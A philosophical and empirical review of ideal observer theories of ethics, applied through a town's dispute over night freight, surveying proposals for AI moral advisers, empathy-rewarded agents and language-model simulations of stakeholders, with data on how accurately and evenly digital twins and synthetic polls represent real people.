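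The theorem doesn't show that Diamond was right either, because φ can curve the other way. Suppose everybody hates uncertainty but the observer hardly minds it. He might want people's fates settled at birth, to spare them the worry, even if this makes their prospects very unequal. Observers could also disagree even if they all knew exactly how well off everyone was. One could add up *U* and choose the freight, while another added up √*U* and chose quiet nights, and they would differ only in how they felt about accidents of birth.

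### The separateness of persons

It makes sense for Chandra to put up with a bad night for the sake of a good week, because she gets both. Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* that utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society as if it were one person, even when Chandra has the bad nights and Ana has the good weeks. Fleurbaey and colleagues connect his objection with Immanuel Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends in themselves and not merely as means to the social good.

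Rawls didn't think every ideal observer makes this mistake. An observer defined only as impartial and well informed could approve of many principles, including Rawls's own. He becomes a utilitarian once we add that he is perfectly sympathetic, because he then feels everyone's satisfactions and frustrations as his own. In his mind, Ana's pleasure in her takings offsets Chandra's misery, and he approves of whatever leaves him with the largest balance of satisfaction. Hare's archangel similarly settles conflicts between people within a single mind. Firth's definition doesn't include perfect sympathy, so it doesn't lead to adding up everyone's interests.

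Ben-Moshe argues that Rawls's charge doesn't apply to Smith's spectator, who is sympathetic but neither fuses people's desires nor tries to maximize anything. This fits Smith's account of how the spectator judges. He can share Chandra's anger about the lorries and Ana's disappointment about her shop without subtracting one from the other. If Ben were furious that anyone had even mentioned sleep, the spectator wouldn't go along with him and would give his fury no weight, however intense, whereas a perfectly sympathetic observer would count it in full. The reply clears Smith of Rawls's charge, but it leaves the spectator without a method for deciding about the road.

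Rawls suggested instead that a benevolent person who cares about people with conflicting interests should imagine that she is about to split into all of them, each with separate experiences and memories. Lewis's chooser lives the three lives one after another, so she can look back on her good years as Ana while she suffers as Chandra. Rawls's chooser becomes all three people at once, and none of them gets the benefit of the total. Rawls thought she would be more likely to choose his principles of justice than the largest total.

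Harsanyi can rightly say that his observer doesn't merge people either, since the observer expects to be exactly one person and doesn't feel several people's pleasures at once. Rawls himself distinguished the chooser behind a veil from the sympathetic spectator. But when the observer averages, he lets the chance of a good life as Ana make up for the chance of a bad one as Chandra. This is reasonable for someone who has both chances, but Chandra never had a chance of being Ana, so nothing makes up for her loss.

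A stronger utilitarian reply is that somebody loses whatever the town does. If it chooses quiet nights, Ana has 0.30 when she could have had 0.90, and Chandra's sleep doesn't compensate her, just as Ana's takings wouldn't compensate Chandra if the freight ran. So Chandra's getting nothing in return isn't enough to rule out the freight. Rawls's objection must be about *how* we weigh one person's loss against other people's gains.

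Replacing *U* with φ(*U*) doesn't really answer the objection, because the observer still adds up different people's gains and weighs the total against one person's loss. The change only affects how much each gain or loss counts. With square roots, Chandra loses about 0.69 from the freight, while Ana and Ben together gain about 0.59, so the observer rejects the freight. But if a second shopkeeper with Ana's numbers moved to the town, the gains would total about 0.99 and the observer would choose the freight.

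Someone who thinks this kind of adding is the mistake could compare people one at a time and side with whoever has the most to lose. Chandra stands to lose 0.76, more than Ana's 0.60 or Ben's 0.30, so she would get her quiet nights however many shopkeepers moved in. But she would get them even if a thousand shopkeepers each stood to lose 0.75.

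## Proposals to build an impartial observer

However the town weighs Chandra's loss, it would do better with a judge who knows the facts and has no family ties to the haulage business. Such people are hard to find, and several researchers have proposed machines that could do some of the job. Some proposals start from Firth's list of traits, and one starts from Rawls's veil of ignorance. Others turn the exercise of changing places into a number that a machine can use to choose what to do.

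### An adviser that works from the user's values

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes software that would recommend choices based on the user's own values. For example, a shopper who cares about hens but has little time to compare egg labels could tell it what she values, and it would gather facts about the farms and recommend the eggs that fit best. If she couldn't state her principles, it could put a series of cases to her and work out rules from her answers. It could also take account of her partner's values when she books a restaurant for two. The software is a design rather than a working program, though the paper mentions an American phone app that already finds restaurants serving vegetarian food or humanely raised meat.

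They compare the adviser with Firth's ideal observer trait by trait. No software could be omniscient, so the user's values determine which facts matter. This avoids the circularity that worried Firth, but only because they are not trying to define "right". Consistency means that the same values, facts and request always produce the same advice. Normality is a trait of the user and the adviser together. They read Firth's dispassion broadly, as having no emotions at all, including love and compassion. The adviser could still tell its user that compassion or anger would be appropriate.

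Suppose Ana tells her adviser that a town should protect its shops, and Chandra tells hers that nobody should lose sleep for the sake of someone else's trade. Ana's adviser recommends the freight and Chandra's recommends quiet nights. Both can be correct, because each piece of advice has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". On Firth's theory, Ana and Chandra would be contradicting each other. Giubilini and Savulescu accept this difference and call their adviser "quasi-relativistic". They don't think ethical relativism is defensible, but they want to respect people's autonomy, and they hope that seeing the full consequences of their principles will lead some users to revise them. For example, a utilitarian who learns that her principles require her to give away half her income may decide to give a third instead, or stop being a utilitarian.

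Relativism alone wouldn't disqualify the adviser, since Brandt defended a relativist version of the ideal observer theory. But a relativist can still require every observer to be disinterested, and this adviser favours nobody "unless specifically instructed to do so". If Ben tells it that he is what matters, it will help him get the lorries through. Giubilini and Savulescu propose "moral filters", chosen with the help of experts, to stop the adviser from recommending such things as killing or stealing, but filters like these wouldn't exclude Ben's selfishness.

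So the adviser isn't an ideal observer. It has some of the observer's competence, but Firth was trying to define how a good judge reacts to the facts, and here the user supplies that reaction. The software isn't designed to take Chandra's nights into account unless the user's values require it.

Users may also lack the stable values the design needs. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) raise this objection in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, citing evidence that moral judgments shift with the framing of a case, such as whether the harm comes from doing something or from failing to do it. Values also change after events such as seeing the video of George Floyd's murder. In their view, a person is never free enough of such influences to enter her true values. This hardly matters for eggs, but it matters more for the road, because Ana might give one set of values if the software asks about supporting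 local business and another if it asks about keeping neighbours awake.

### Correcting judgments about kidneys

Another approach is to start with people's moral judgments and try to remove their faults. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) begin *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* with a transplant surgeon who told them about a call he got at three in the morning. A donor had died in a car crash, and he had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would receive the kidney. He was groggy, he couldn't review the charts, and he presumably liked some patients more than others.

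In their method, researchers first ask the public and medical staff which features of a patient should influence who gets a kidney and which should not. They tidy the list, add features that ethicists have proposed, and check the result with new participants. Participants then compare two patients, one of whom might be younger while the other has waited longer, and either give the kidney to one of them or flip a coin. A machine learning program uses many such choices to build a model that predicts what each participant would say about new cases. Because the model uses features that people named, it may also show why a participant chose one patient over another.

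In their preliminary surveys, the vast majority of respondents agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney. Almost everyone thought the decision should depend on urgency, time on the waiting list and the likelihood of success. People disagreed about whether it should also take into account a patient's criminal record or how many children or elderly relatives depend on the patient.

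So far the model only predicts what people do say. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want it to predict what they *would* say if they were informed, rational and impartial, and they suggest an experiment for each kind of fault:

- For ignorance, give participants different amounts of information and measure how their choices change. Someone might favour a patient of 30 over one of 50, then change her mind on learning that both would live equally long after the operation.
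- For confusion, vary how much participants have to consider at once. If a feature carries great weight when patients differ in nine ways but not when they differ in three, the complexity may have confused people.
- For bias, hide the features that people agree are irrelevant. Others, like a postcode, can still stand in for race, so researchers would also compare how often otherwise similar black and white patients get the kidney, and adjust the model.

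The surgeon could then compare his sleepy judgment with the model's prediction of his own corrected one. If they differed, he would have a reason to stop and think, or to consult someone. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat the corrected judgment as evidence of what is right, whereas Firth would say that it makes a choice right. Theirs is a more modest use of the theory and easier to defend.

This comes closer to an ideal observer than the first adviser, because it changes people's judgments in the ways Firth's traits require. But the authors had not tested all of these corrections, and they admit that confusion is hard to distinguish from reasonable sensitivity to context. The experiments also show only how judgments change with the amounts of information researchers provide, so any claim about what participants would say if they knew everything is an extrapolation.

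The definition of bias also depends on the survey. Race counts as a bias partly because participants agree that it is one, although the authors say one could exclude it on other grounds. In a slaveholding society, the same survey might have listed slavery among the relevant features. The method would then produce something like Ben-Moshe's societal spectator, who accepts his society's standards.

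None of the experiments tests for a failure of imagination, which Firth's requirement of omnipercipience rules out. Participants could know every fact about dialysis and still have no idea what a week of it is like. Researchers could perhaps correct for this by letting some participants spend time with patients and comparing their choices with other people's. The participants would still disagree with one another. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call the general method "artificial improved democracy" and suggest combining individual models into models of groups, but say it isn't clear how best to combine them.

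### Deferring to the machine

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg hope that people will come to use moral software as drivers use satellite navigation, trusting it even against their instincts. In *Rage against the authority machines*, the critics Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) cite research suggesting that habitual users of satellite navigation get worse at finding their own way. They think that people who leave moral questions to a machine could similarly lose the ability to answer them, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. Someone who had followed good advice for years without understanding it would be no better a person once the software stopped working.

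Landes and colleagues distinguish *deference* from *inspiration*. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she takes his word for it, she defers to him. If he points at the window and she looks, he has inspired her to find out for herself. She learns that it is raining either way, but her knowledge depends on his reliability only if she defers. Landes and colleagues want moral advisers to inspire users in this sense, so they favour "Socratic" designs, which question users instead of telling them what to do.

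Defenders of advisers have two replies. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think that critics exaggerate the danger, and that fewer moral mistakes would outweigh it. Liu and colleagues, who share some of the worry, point out that a user can reject the advice, ignore it or get a second opinion. How much these replies help depends on the case. The surgeon at three in the morning needs to choose well within minutes, and it matters little to his patients whether the choice improves his character. The townspeople will go on living beside each other, so it matters more to them that Ana comes to see what the lorries do to Chandra.

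A source of inspiration also doesn't have to be reliable, as an authority does, so we may not need to build an ideal observer at all. In another of the paper's examples, Rahij jokes that Sonja has botched the statistics in her new paper, and the joke makes her notice that she has. A machine with nothing like Firth's traits could likewise ask Ana a question that gets her to imagine Chandra's bedroom, and Ana could then judge for herself.

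### Accumulating identities instead of removing them

Large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous collections of writing, may offer another route to impartiality. People can't forget who they are, so a rich man who imagines himself behind Rawls's veil of ignorance still has a rich man's memories. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out that a language model has no wealth, citizenship or childhood to forget, yet has learned from the arguments and testimony of people with a vast range of identities. He suggests that a model might reach impartiality by accumulating identities rather than removing them, as Rawls does. He calls this a "view from everywhere", in contrast to Thomas Nagel's "the view from nowhere".

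The idea makes the model more like Harsanyi's observer than Rawls's chooser, since Harsanyi's observer also takes on everyone's tastes. But Harsanyi's observer gives every person the same weight, which a language model does not. Neuman warns against thinking of its training text as "twenty trillion equally weighted votes". Literate and affluent people produce more text than others, and marginalized groups often appear only in descriptions by outsiders. If Ana writes a weekly column about the high street and Ben writes nothing, a model trained on the town's newspapers will learn much more about shops than about driving a lorry at night. Developers could add text from people like Ben, but Neuman sees no neutral way to decide how much.

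Suppose a model advises the town to keep its nights quiet because Chandra would otherwise be the worst off. Neuman gives four possible explanations for advice that looks impartial. The model may be reasoning as Rawls recommends, by ignoring who people are and protecting the worst off. It may be producing a statistical compromise between the positions in its training text. It may be repeating the outlook of the educated, English-speaking professionals who wrote much of that text. Or the developers may have rewarded it, in a later stage of training, for talking about fairness, inclusion and the avoidance of harm. Any of these could produce the same advice, so we can't tell from the advice alone which explanation is true.

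He therefore proposes to vary the circumstances and see whether the advice changes. In one condition, the model gets a dilemma but no identity. In others, researchers tell it that it is rich or poor, or an employer or a worker. In a veiled condition, they say it doesn't know which position it will occupy, and in further conditions they also state the odds. A model that reasons as Rawls recommends should give much the same advice whichever identity it is given.

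A model might repeat common opinions about familiar groups, so Neuman would also use invented ones, the Orins, Belans and Taves, and specify each group's size, income, health and exposure to risk. If the advice changes when researchers replace only these names with real ones, the model is responding to the names. Another test makes a traditionally dominant group the poorest. Finally, researchers could compare a model that has learned only from text with later versions of the same model. If concern for the worst-off appeared only in the later versions, the rewards developers used in training would be the likely cause. It would be harder to tell whether the model's advice reflected a compromise between everyone's opinions or the outlook of professionals, since both would already be present in the earliest version.

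Some of the tests measure agreement with Rawls's principles rather than impartiality. Neuman expects a Rawlsian model to resist policies that impose severe losses on a few badly placed people for a modest gain in the total. Harsanyi's observer, who lets the lorries in for a gain of 0.14, would fail this test although he favours nobody. Neuman wants a separate condition that gives the model an equal chance of being each person because he knows the two theories can disagree.

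Nobody yet knows how well models would do. Neuman's abstract mentions data comparing human judgments with those of models at different stages of training, but Draft 2.0 of the paper contains no results. He presents the view from everywhere as a hypothesis and gives models only an advisory role. If a government asked a model what a community thinks instead of asking the community, he would call it "technocratic ventriloquism". He also doubts that models will always lack a stake, because a system with a lasting memory, long-term objectives and a position in an organization could become an interested party.

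### Learning from one's own time in the vat

A language model at least learns from text in which people express concern for one another, but a machine that learns by trial and error learns only from its rewards. If those rewards come only from reaching a destination, it will pass a drowning child on the way. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind*, try to build concern for others into the rewards. Their test is based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in.

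Their agent moves around a small grid. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step. It can smash any vats next to it, and if it enters a vat, it is stuck there until the round ends. It gets no explicit reward for rescuing anyone or leaving vats intact.

While the agent learns its task, it also learns what its situation would be worth if it had other goals. The program makes up *N* sets of random rewards. For each set *i*, it uses the agent's own moves to estimate *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*), roughly the best total reward available after taking action *a* in state *s*. The empathy reward for an action is then

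*R*(*s*, *a*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [*Q*ᵢ(*s*ₒ, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*ₒ, ∅)],

where *s*ₒ is the *other* individual's state and ∅ means doing nothing. In words, the agent puts the other's situation into value functions that it learned from its own experience, and measures how much the action would improve on inaction.

This favours rescue because being out of the vat usually helps, whatever the goals turn out to be. As a simplified case, suppose each square carries one random reward between 0 and 1. A captive gets the reward on his own square, which averages 0.5, while someone free to walk to the best of ten squares can expect about 0.91.

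Tong and colleagues add this empathy reward to the reward for the task. They also subtract a penalty for actions that reduce the agent's own prospects under the random goals, which discourages needless damage. The table shows their results for two of the six grids. In the first, an empty vat stands on the shortest route to the goal, and in the second, a person is stuck in a vat off that route.

| Rewards in training | Empty vat left intact | Person rescued |
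|---|---|---|
| Task only | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Task and damage penalty | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Task and empathy | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| All three | 99.2% | 99.8% |

In another grid, the occupied vat stood in the way, and the agent with only the task reward freed the person 98.7% of the time because doing so gave it a shorter path. Someone who saw only that grid would have thought the agent was altruistic. A language model's kind words may likewise have a cause other than altruism.

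In Tong and colleagues' method, the agent applies value functions from its own experience to somebody else's position, which is imagine-self perspective-taking. They describe the method as based on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, but their formula includes nothing about what the person in the vat believes or wants.

This method is an unusual form of imagine-self because the agent ignores its own task. In an earlier method, Empathy DQN, the agent judged the other's situation by its own task, much as the hospital visitor judged his colleague's by his own taste for company. That agent did badly when a rescue required a detour. Averaging over random goals removes the agent's own tastes without substituting the other person's. This is enough when someone is drowning in a vat, because almost any goal is easier to pursue outside it, but the agent would also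 smash the vat of a child who wanted to stay inside for a game of hide-and-seek.

The agent also assumes that other people's bodies work as its own does. If it could climb out of vats, its value functions would assign little harm to being inside one, and it might leave someone in a vat who couldn't climb out. The heavy sleeper made the same mistake when he pictured his own nights in Chandra's bedroom. The agent also never has to choose between people, because helping one person doesn't hurt another in any of the six grids.

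### Predicting a partner and giving weight to his interests

An agent could instead learn about the particular individual it is dealing with. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) simulates pairs of agents that do this while playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

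Each agent observes its partner's moves and estimates how inclined he is to cooperate, how much he returns favours, how predictable he is, and how much weight he gives to other people's interests. This is much nearer to imagine-other, though it concerns what the partner will *do* rather than what his life is like. A separate number, λ, sets how much the partner's points count:

*G*(*a*) = (1 − λ) *G*self(*a*) + λ *G*other(*a*).

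The agent tends to choose the action with the lowest *G*. In active inference, a framework from neuroscience, *G* stands for "expected free energy", but in these games *G*self and *G*other are just each player's expected points with a minus sign. (Agents that estimate their partner's traits also get some credit for moves that would teach them more about him.)

We can use the payoffs to estimate the λ at which cooperation should begin. Against a partner who cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 to the agent and defecting is worth 5(1 − λ), so cooperating is better once λ is above 0.4. Against a partner who defects, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better once λ is above 0.2. In the simulations, when both agents had the same λ, they cooperated with each other in 20% of rounds at λ = 0.3, 53% at 0.4, 83% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.7.

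To separate prediction from concern, Albarracin and colleagues compared agents that were equally able to learn about their partners and differed only in λ. Pairs with λ = 0 never cooperated, while pairs with λ = 0.6 cooperated in 95% of rounds. The formula nearly guarantees this result, because at λ = 0 it ignores the partner's points, and defecting always earns more in a single round. The result doesn't refute Hare's view that fully knowing someone's suffering brings concern, because these agents only predict moves.

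At λ = 0.3, an agent that considered only the current round cooperated 47% of the time with a partner who copied its previous move. When it planned two rounds ahead, it cooperated 95% of the time. Its concern for the partner hadn't changed, but it now took into account that the partner would return its cooperation. The increase therefore came from self-interest, much as Kant's shopkeeper gives the right change because honesty is good for business.

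Concern without any such calculation left agents open to exploitation. With λ = 0.6, an agent kept cooperating with a partner who always defected, and earned nothing while the partner earned 5 points a round. The agent had predicted the defections almost perfectly, but cooperating was still correct by its own formula, which valued the partner's 5 points at 3 and defecting at 1. Smith's spectator would resent this treatment on the agent's behalf, but the formula has no term for resentment.

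Albarracin and colleagues suggest, but haven't yet tried, letting λ fall when the partner shows no concern in return. That would suit a player whom others can cheat, but it would be a strange rule for an impartial judge, since Chandra's sleep matters no less if she has never done anything for Ana. A judge would do better to keep λ at one-half, so that both players count equally. The agent would then maximize the average of the two players' points, as Harsanyi's observer would if he had an even chance of being either. It could do this only because the researchers had put both players' points on one scale and told the agent how many each received.

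## How accurately and how evenly machines simulate the people affected

If the town asked a machine for advice about the road, the machine would have to work out how many points Ana, Ben and Chandra would each get, because nobody could tell it. One way is *stakeholder simulation*, in which a model produces the judgments or interests of each party a decision affects. Researchers already try this on real policies. For example, in *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), simulated adults with different skills evaluate Canada's national AI strategy.

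To help an impartial judge, a simulation would have to identify everyone affected, predict what each person would say, represent what each outcome would be like for them, and be about equally accurate for everyone. Most of the recent evidence is about prediction, because researchers can compare a predicted answer with the one a person gave, but have no similar way to check whether a model represents what a sleepless night is like.

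### How well people do it

Human beings set a fairly low standard for machines to meet. Before 2018, few experiments had tested whether trying to take another person's perspective makes anyone more accurate about that person, and some of those had confused accuracy with being less self-centred. Someone who stops assuming that everybody shares her tastes may start making a different mistake. *Perspective mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) describes 25 experiments that told people to adopt another person's perspective and tested how well they understood that person. The magazine Nautilus reports that the instruction didn't make them more accurate. The paper concludes that understanding another mind requires *getting* the person's perspective rather than taking it. In *Be Mindwise*, Epley recommends asking and listening, and warns that when two sides are in conflict, imagining the other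 side's view can drive them further apart.

This doesn't contradict Lobchuk's results with caregivers. Lobchuk compared two ways of imagining, and the better one may still be no more accurate than not trying to imagine at all. But the 25 experiments suggest that Firth's omnipercipience would be hard to approach by effort alone. Ana can spend hours picturing Chandra's bedroom and still get it wrong, when she could have asked Chandra.

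### Twins of real people

A *persona prompt* gives a language model a short description of a person, such as a shopkeeper's age, race, sex and politics, and asks it to answer as that person would. A *digital twin* is a model given much more information about one real person, such as an interview or her answers to hundreds of questions. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) argues that the right test for either is to hold back some of a real person's answers and see whether the model can predict them.

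*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging test of this kind. An AI voice interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then completed the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of attitudes, took a personality test, and played games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The participants' answers date from 2024, but Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. The table shows how often each method matched a participant's answer on the General Social Survey.

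| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Demographic description | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

A model given only a person's demographics did hardly better than if it had given everyone the most common answer. Adding the interview and survey answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency. It also made the model's answers more specific to the person. In a subset of 200 participants, simulations based on demographics agreed with the individual 61% of the time, but agreed 75% of the time with a simulation given no personal information. With the interview and survey answers, those figures were 73% and 64%.

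The twins did no better in the games, where participants decided how much money to share or entrust to others. Their average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. They behaved too much like people out to maximize their earnings. A long interview apparently tells a model a good deal about a person's opinions and little about what she will do when generosity costs her something. (Three of the authors founded a company that sells simulations of this kind, a fourth owns part of it, and a fifth founded a similar company. They had designed the study and collected the data before either company existed.)

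Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much poorer results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to 19 new studies on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones averaged 0.20, about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence. On a measure where 1 means no error, the twins scored 0.748, personas with only demographic information 0.746, and the model with no information about the person 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629, so a score that looks good can be weak evidence of accuracy. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) makes the same point about personality tests, where a model can keep its average error low by staying near the population average, without having learned anything about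 the individual.

The models may explain some of the difference. Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1, though they did little better with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The questions probably matter too. Park and colleagues' twins answered questions from the General Social Survey after being given the person's other answers to the same survey, while Peng and colleagues' twins were asked about new topics. A question about one town's lorries is more like those Peng and colleagues asked, so the lower figures seem safer to rely on.

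People may also be hard to predict. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical program on up to 650 other participants' answers to the same question it had to predict, and the correlation between its predictions and the real answers stayed below 0.29.

### Simulated groups

In Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), a model's errors about different people often didn't cancel out, though such canceling should make groups easier to simulate than individuals. Pew gave Claude Opus 4.6 detailed profiles of real members of its survey panel and had it answer three surveys on their behalf. The smallest survey included 3,398 people, according to Pew's *Methodology* (2026). Over nearly 300 questions, the simulated percentages were wrong by an average of 12 points.

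The twins also agreed with one another too much. Nearly half of the questions had at least one answer that no twin chose. In the simulation, 97% of Hispanic adults were likely to follow the World Cup, when the real figure was 43%. A companion analysis, *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), reports that 98% of the twins thought China gains more than the United States from trade between the two countries, 56 points above the real share. A town simulated this way might leave out people whose views are unusual for their group, such as a shopkeeper who hates lorries or a roadside resident who works nights and doesn't care about them.

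Models can do better than this on familiar material. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that correctly predicted which way groups would differ 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics and 50% for chance. When the system was tested on questions held back from kinds of survey it had trained on, about 4.5% of its simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. That is close, but using the national figure for every group would have left only 5.6% to change, so knowing the group added little accuracy.

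Morris, Leff and Enns report a similar dependence on familiar questions in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* One of their systems came within about two points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on subjects pollsters seldom ask about. Verasight, which published their report, is a polling company with an interest in the result, but Pew has found much the same. Nobody has polled the town about night freight, so a model would have little data for predicting what its residents think.

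### Whether the errors are even

The errors Pew found were larger for some groups than for others, averaging 16.1 points for Republicans and 13.6 for Democrats, and 15.1 for Black adults and 12.5 for White adults. Smaller groups give noisier survey results, which may explain a little of the difference. In *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), Pew found a larger gap between the parties on one question, approval of Trump. The simulation came within three points of Democrats' real approval. Republicans' approval had fallen to 69% by April 2026, but the simulation still put it at 88%, as it had in January. A model trained on old text will be least accurate for people who have recently changed their minds.

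Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. When Park and colleagues gave their simulations only demographics, accuracy differed by 6.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted education levels. With interviews and surveys, the difference fell to 2.7 points, no larger than the difference in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers. The gap between income groups also shrank, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, and using interviews without surveys widened the gap by race.

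An impartial observer who gives everyone equal weight can still reach the wrong verdict if he is more accurate about some people than others. Suppose Chandra's quiet nights are really worth 0.96, but the model has more information about people who sleep normally and values those nights at 0.80. Its other estimates are correct.

| | True change from freight | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +0.60 | +0.60 |
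| Ben | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Chandra | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| Total | −0.02 | +0.14 |

The model understates Chandra's loss by 0.16 out of 0.92, or about 17%. The true total favours quiet nights, but the model recommends the freight. Each person counts for one-third in the model's average, but equal weights don't correct an error in the numbers they multiply. The town could correct it by counting Chandra's estimated loss 1.21 times, but it would have to ask her to find out how large the error was.

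If the model had understated everyone's gains and losses by the same 17%, its estimates would have been about 0.74 for Ana's and Ben's combined gains and 0.76 for Chandra's loss, and quiet nights would still have won. So a model that is equally wrong about everyone can do better than one that is exactly right about two people out of three. The errors also have to be in the same direction. If the model overstated Ana's and Ben's gains by 5% and understated Chandra's loss by 5%, the estimates would be 0.945 for the gains and 0.874 for the loss, and the freight would win.

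This decision was close, and a model's errors often won't change the choice. If a second resident beside the road had the same true and estimated values as Chandra, the model would choose quiet nights even though it made the same mistake about both residents.

A model whose answers vary too little can make this kind of error without any prejudice against Chandra. Answers from Park and colleagues' best prompted twins had 87% of the spread of real people's answers, and those from demographic personas had 70%. If a model pulled the three residents' figures towards the town's average, they would look more alike but the total wouldn't change. A model is more likely to pull them towards the average for people in general, most of whom don't live beside a freight route. Suppose a typical person would gain 0.10 from night lorries, through quicker deliveries, and the model moves each resident's true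 figure 13% of the way towards that. Ana then gains 0.535, Ben gains 0.274 and Chandra loses 0.787. The total now favours the freight by about 0.02, because the model has made Chandra slightly more like someone who lives elsewhere.

### What the lorries are like for Chandra

Even a correct prediction of what Chandra would say doesn't measure what she goes through. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people from similar backgrounds who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only their demographics might answer 3 for both. Twins given their full records might answer 3 and 5, which gets the order and the gap right but is a point too high for each. The error cancels out when we compare these two people with each other, but not when we compare either of them with a third person whose twin is accurate.

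People also use rating scales differently. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people from 75 countries rate chatbots' replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They chose the slider because it shows how strongly someone prefers one reply to another, but they acknowledge that its scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are. If Chandra would rate her nights 2 out of 7 and her twin's rating is also 2, the twin's rating is perfectly accurate, but we still don't know whether her 2 is as bad as Ana's 2.

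Neuman grants that language models have no direct experience of hunger or humiliation, even if they contain many descriptions of both. That needn't matter if an observer can deduce people's satisfaction from psychological laws, as Mongin reads Harsanyi to say. But a language model has at best learned a rough version of those laws from what people have written, and we can't tell from survey answers whether it has them right.

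### Running each person separately

A machine has one advantage over a human observer, which is that it can simulate Ana and Chandra in separate runs without carrying anything over from one to the other. This resolves Sobel's worry that earlier lives would affect how an observer experiences later ones, and Rosati's worry that nobody can be devout and sceptical at once.

But something still has to compare the reports these runs produce. If Ana's run gives her quiet nights a value of 0.30 and Chandra's gives hers 0.80, the numbers are comparable only if both runs used the same scale. We could tell each run that 1 stands for an excellent life, but an accurate simulation of Ana will use Ana's idea of an excellent life. We could have a third run judge between the reports, but it would need standards of its own, as Harsanyi's observer does, and another system might have different ones. When Pew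 put some of its questions to two models, GPT-5.1's answers made the public look more extreme than it is, and Claude Opus 4.6's made it look more moderate. Two such models, used as judges, could easily disagree about whether to double Chandra's scale.

A defender might answer that one model wrote both reports, so they share a scale, as readings from one thermometer do. A finding by Peng and colleagues partly supports this. Their twins' answers were closer to the model's default answers (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). Reports shaped so much by the model may well be comparable, but their shared scale would come from the model's own habits, which come from neither Ana nor Chandra and may not be right about either. As the twins become more faithful, each will use numbers more like the person it represents, and the shared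 scale will start to disappear.

If each person is simulated in a separate run, no single mind has to consider every life at once. Comparing the lives is still as hard as before, but it now happens in a later step, where it may be easier to overlook because each life already has a number.

### People who leave little text, or none

In all these experiments, researchers chose whom to simulate. Pew started from its panel, and Park and colleagues from the adults they had recruited. The results therefore don't show whether a machine asked about night freight would have identified Chandra as someone affected. Researchers could test this by giving a model the original proposals from old planning disputes and counting how many of the eventual objectors it predicts. The test would be harder with objectors whose complaints nobody had written about before.

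Some people who are easy to list are hard to simulate because they have written so little. Peng and colleagues' digital twins did better for educated people and moderates, plausibly, they think, because models learn from more text by those groups. Interviews can help, since someone who never writes may talk freely, and the interviews needn't be very long. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

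The difficulty is reaching people to interview. Park and colleagues wanted 10.6% of their participants to be people without a high school degree but got 2.3%, and they interviewed only in English. Kirk and colleagues recruited separately in 33 countries to balance their sample, but it was still disproportionately white, Western and educated. People who leave little text for a model to learn from often don't sign up for studies either.

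An infant who sleeps beside the road can't give an interview, and he has no opinion about freight for a model to predict. But a model can use evidence about his interests, such as what parents and doctors have written about babies' sleep, and a monitor beside the cot could record how often the lorries wake him. The same goes for a dog in the yard or the hedgehogs that cross the road after dark, except that everything written about them is by humans, who tend to imagine themselves in the animal's place. A model could easily write a moving speech for a hedgehog, which might influence the meeting more than the ecological survey behind it but would contain no more evidence.

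Nobody can yet check a prediction of what future residents will think. The policy may also affect who those residents are and what they mind. Light sleepers may avoid a town with night lorries, and children who grow up with the noise may hardly notice it. The acceptance principle gives little guidance here, because the town would be choosing some of the preferences along with the policy.

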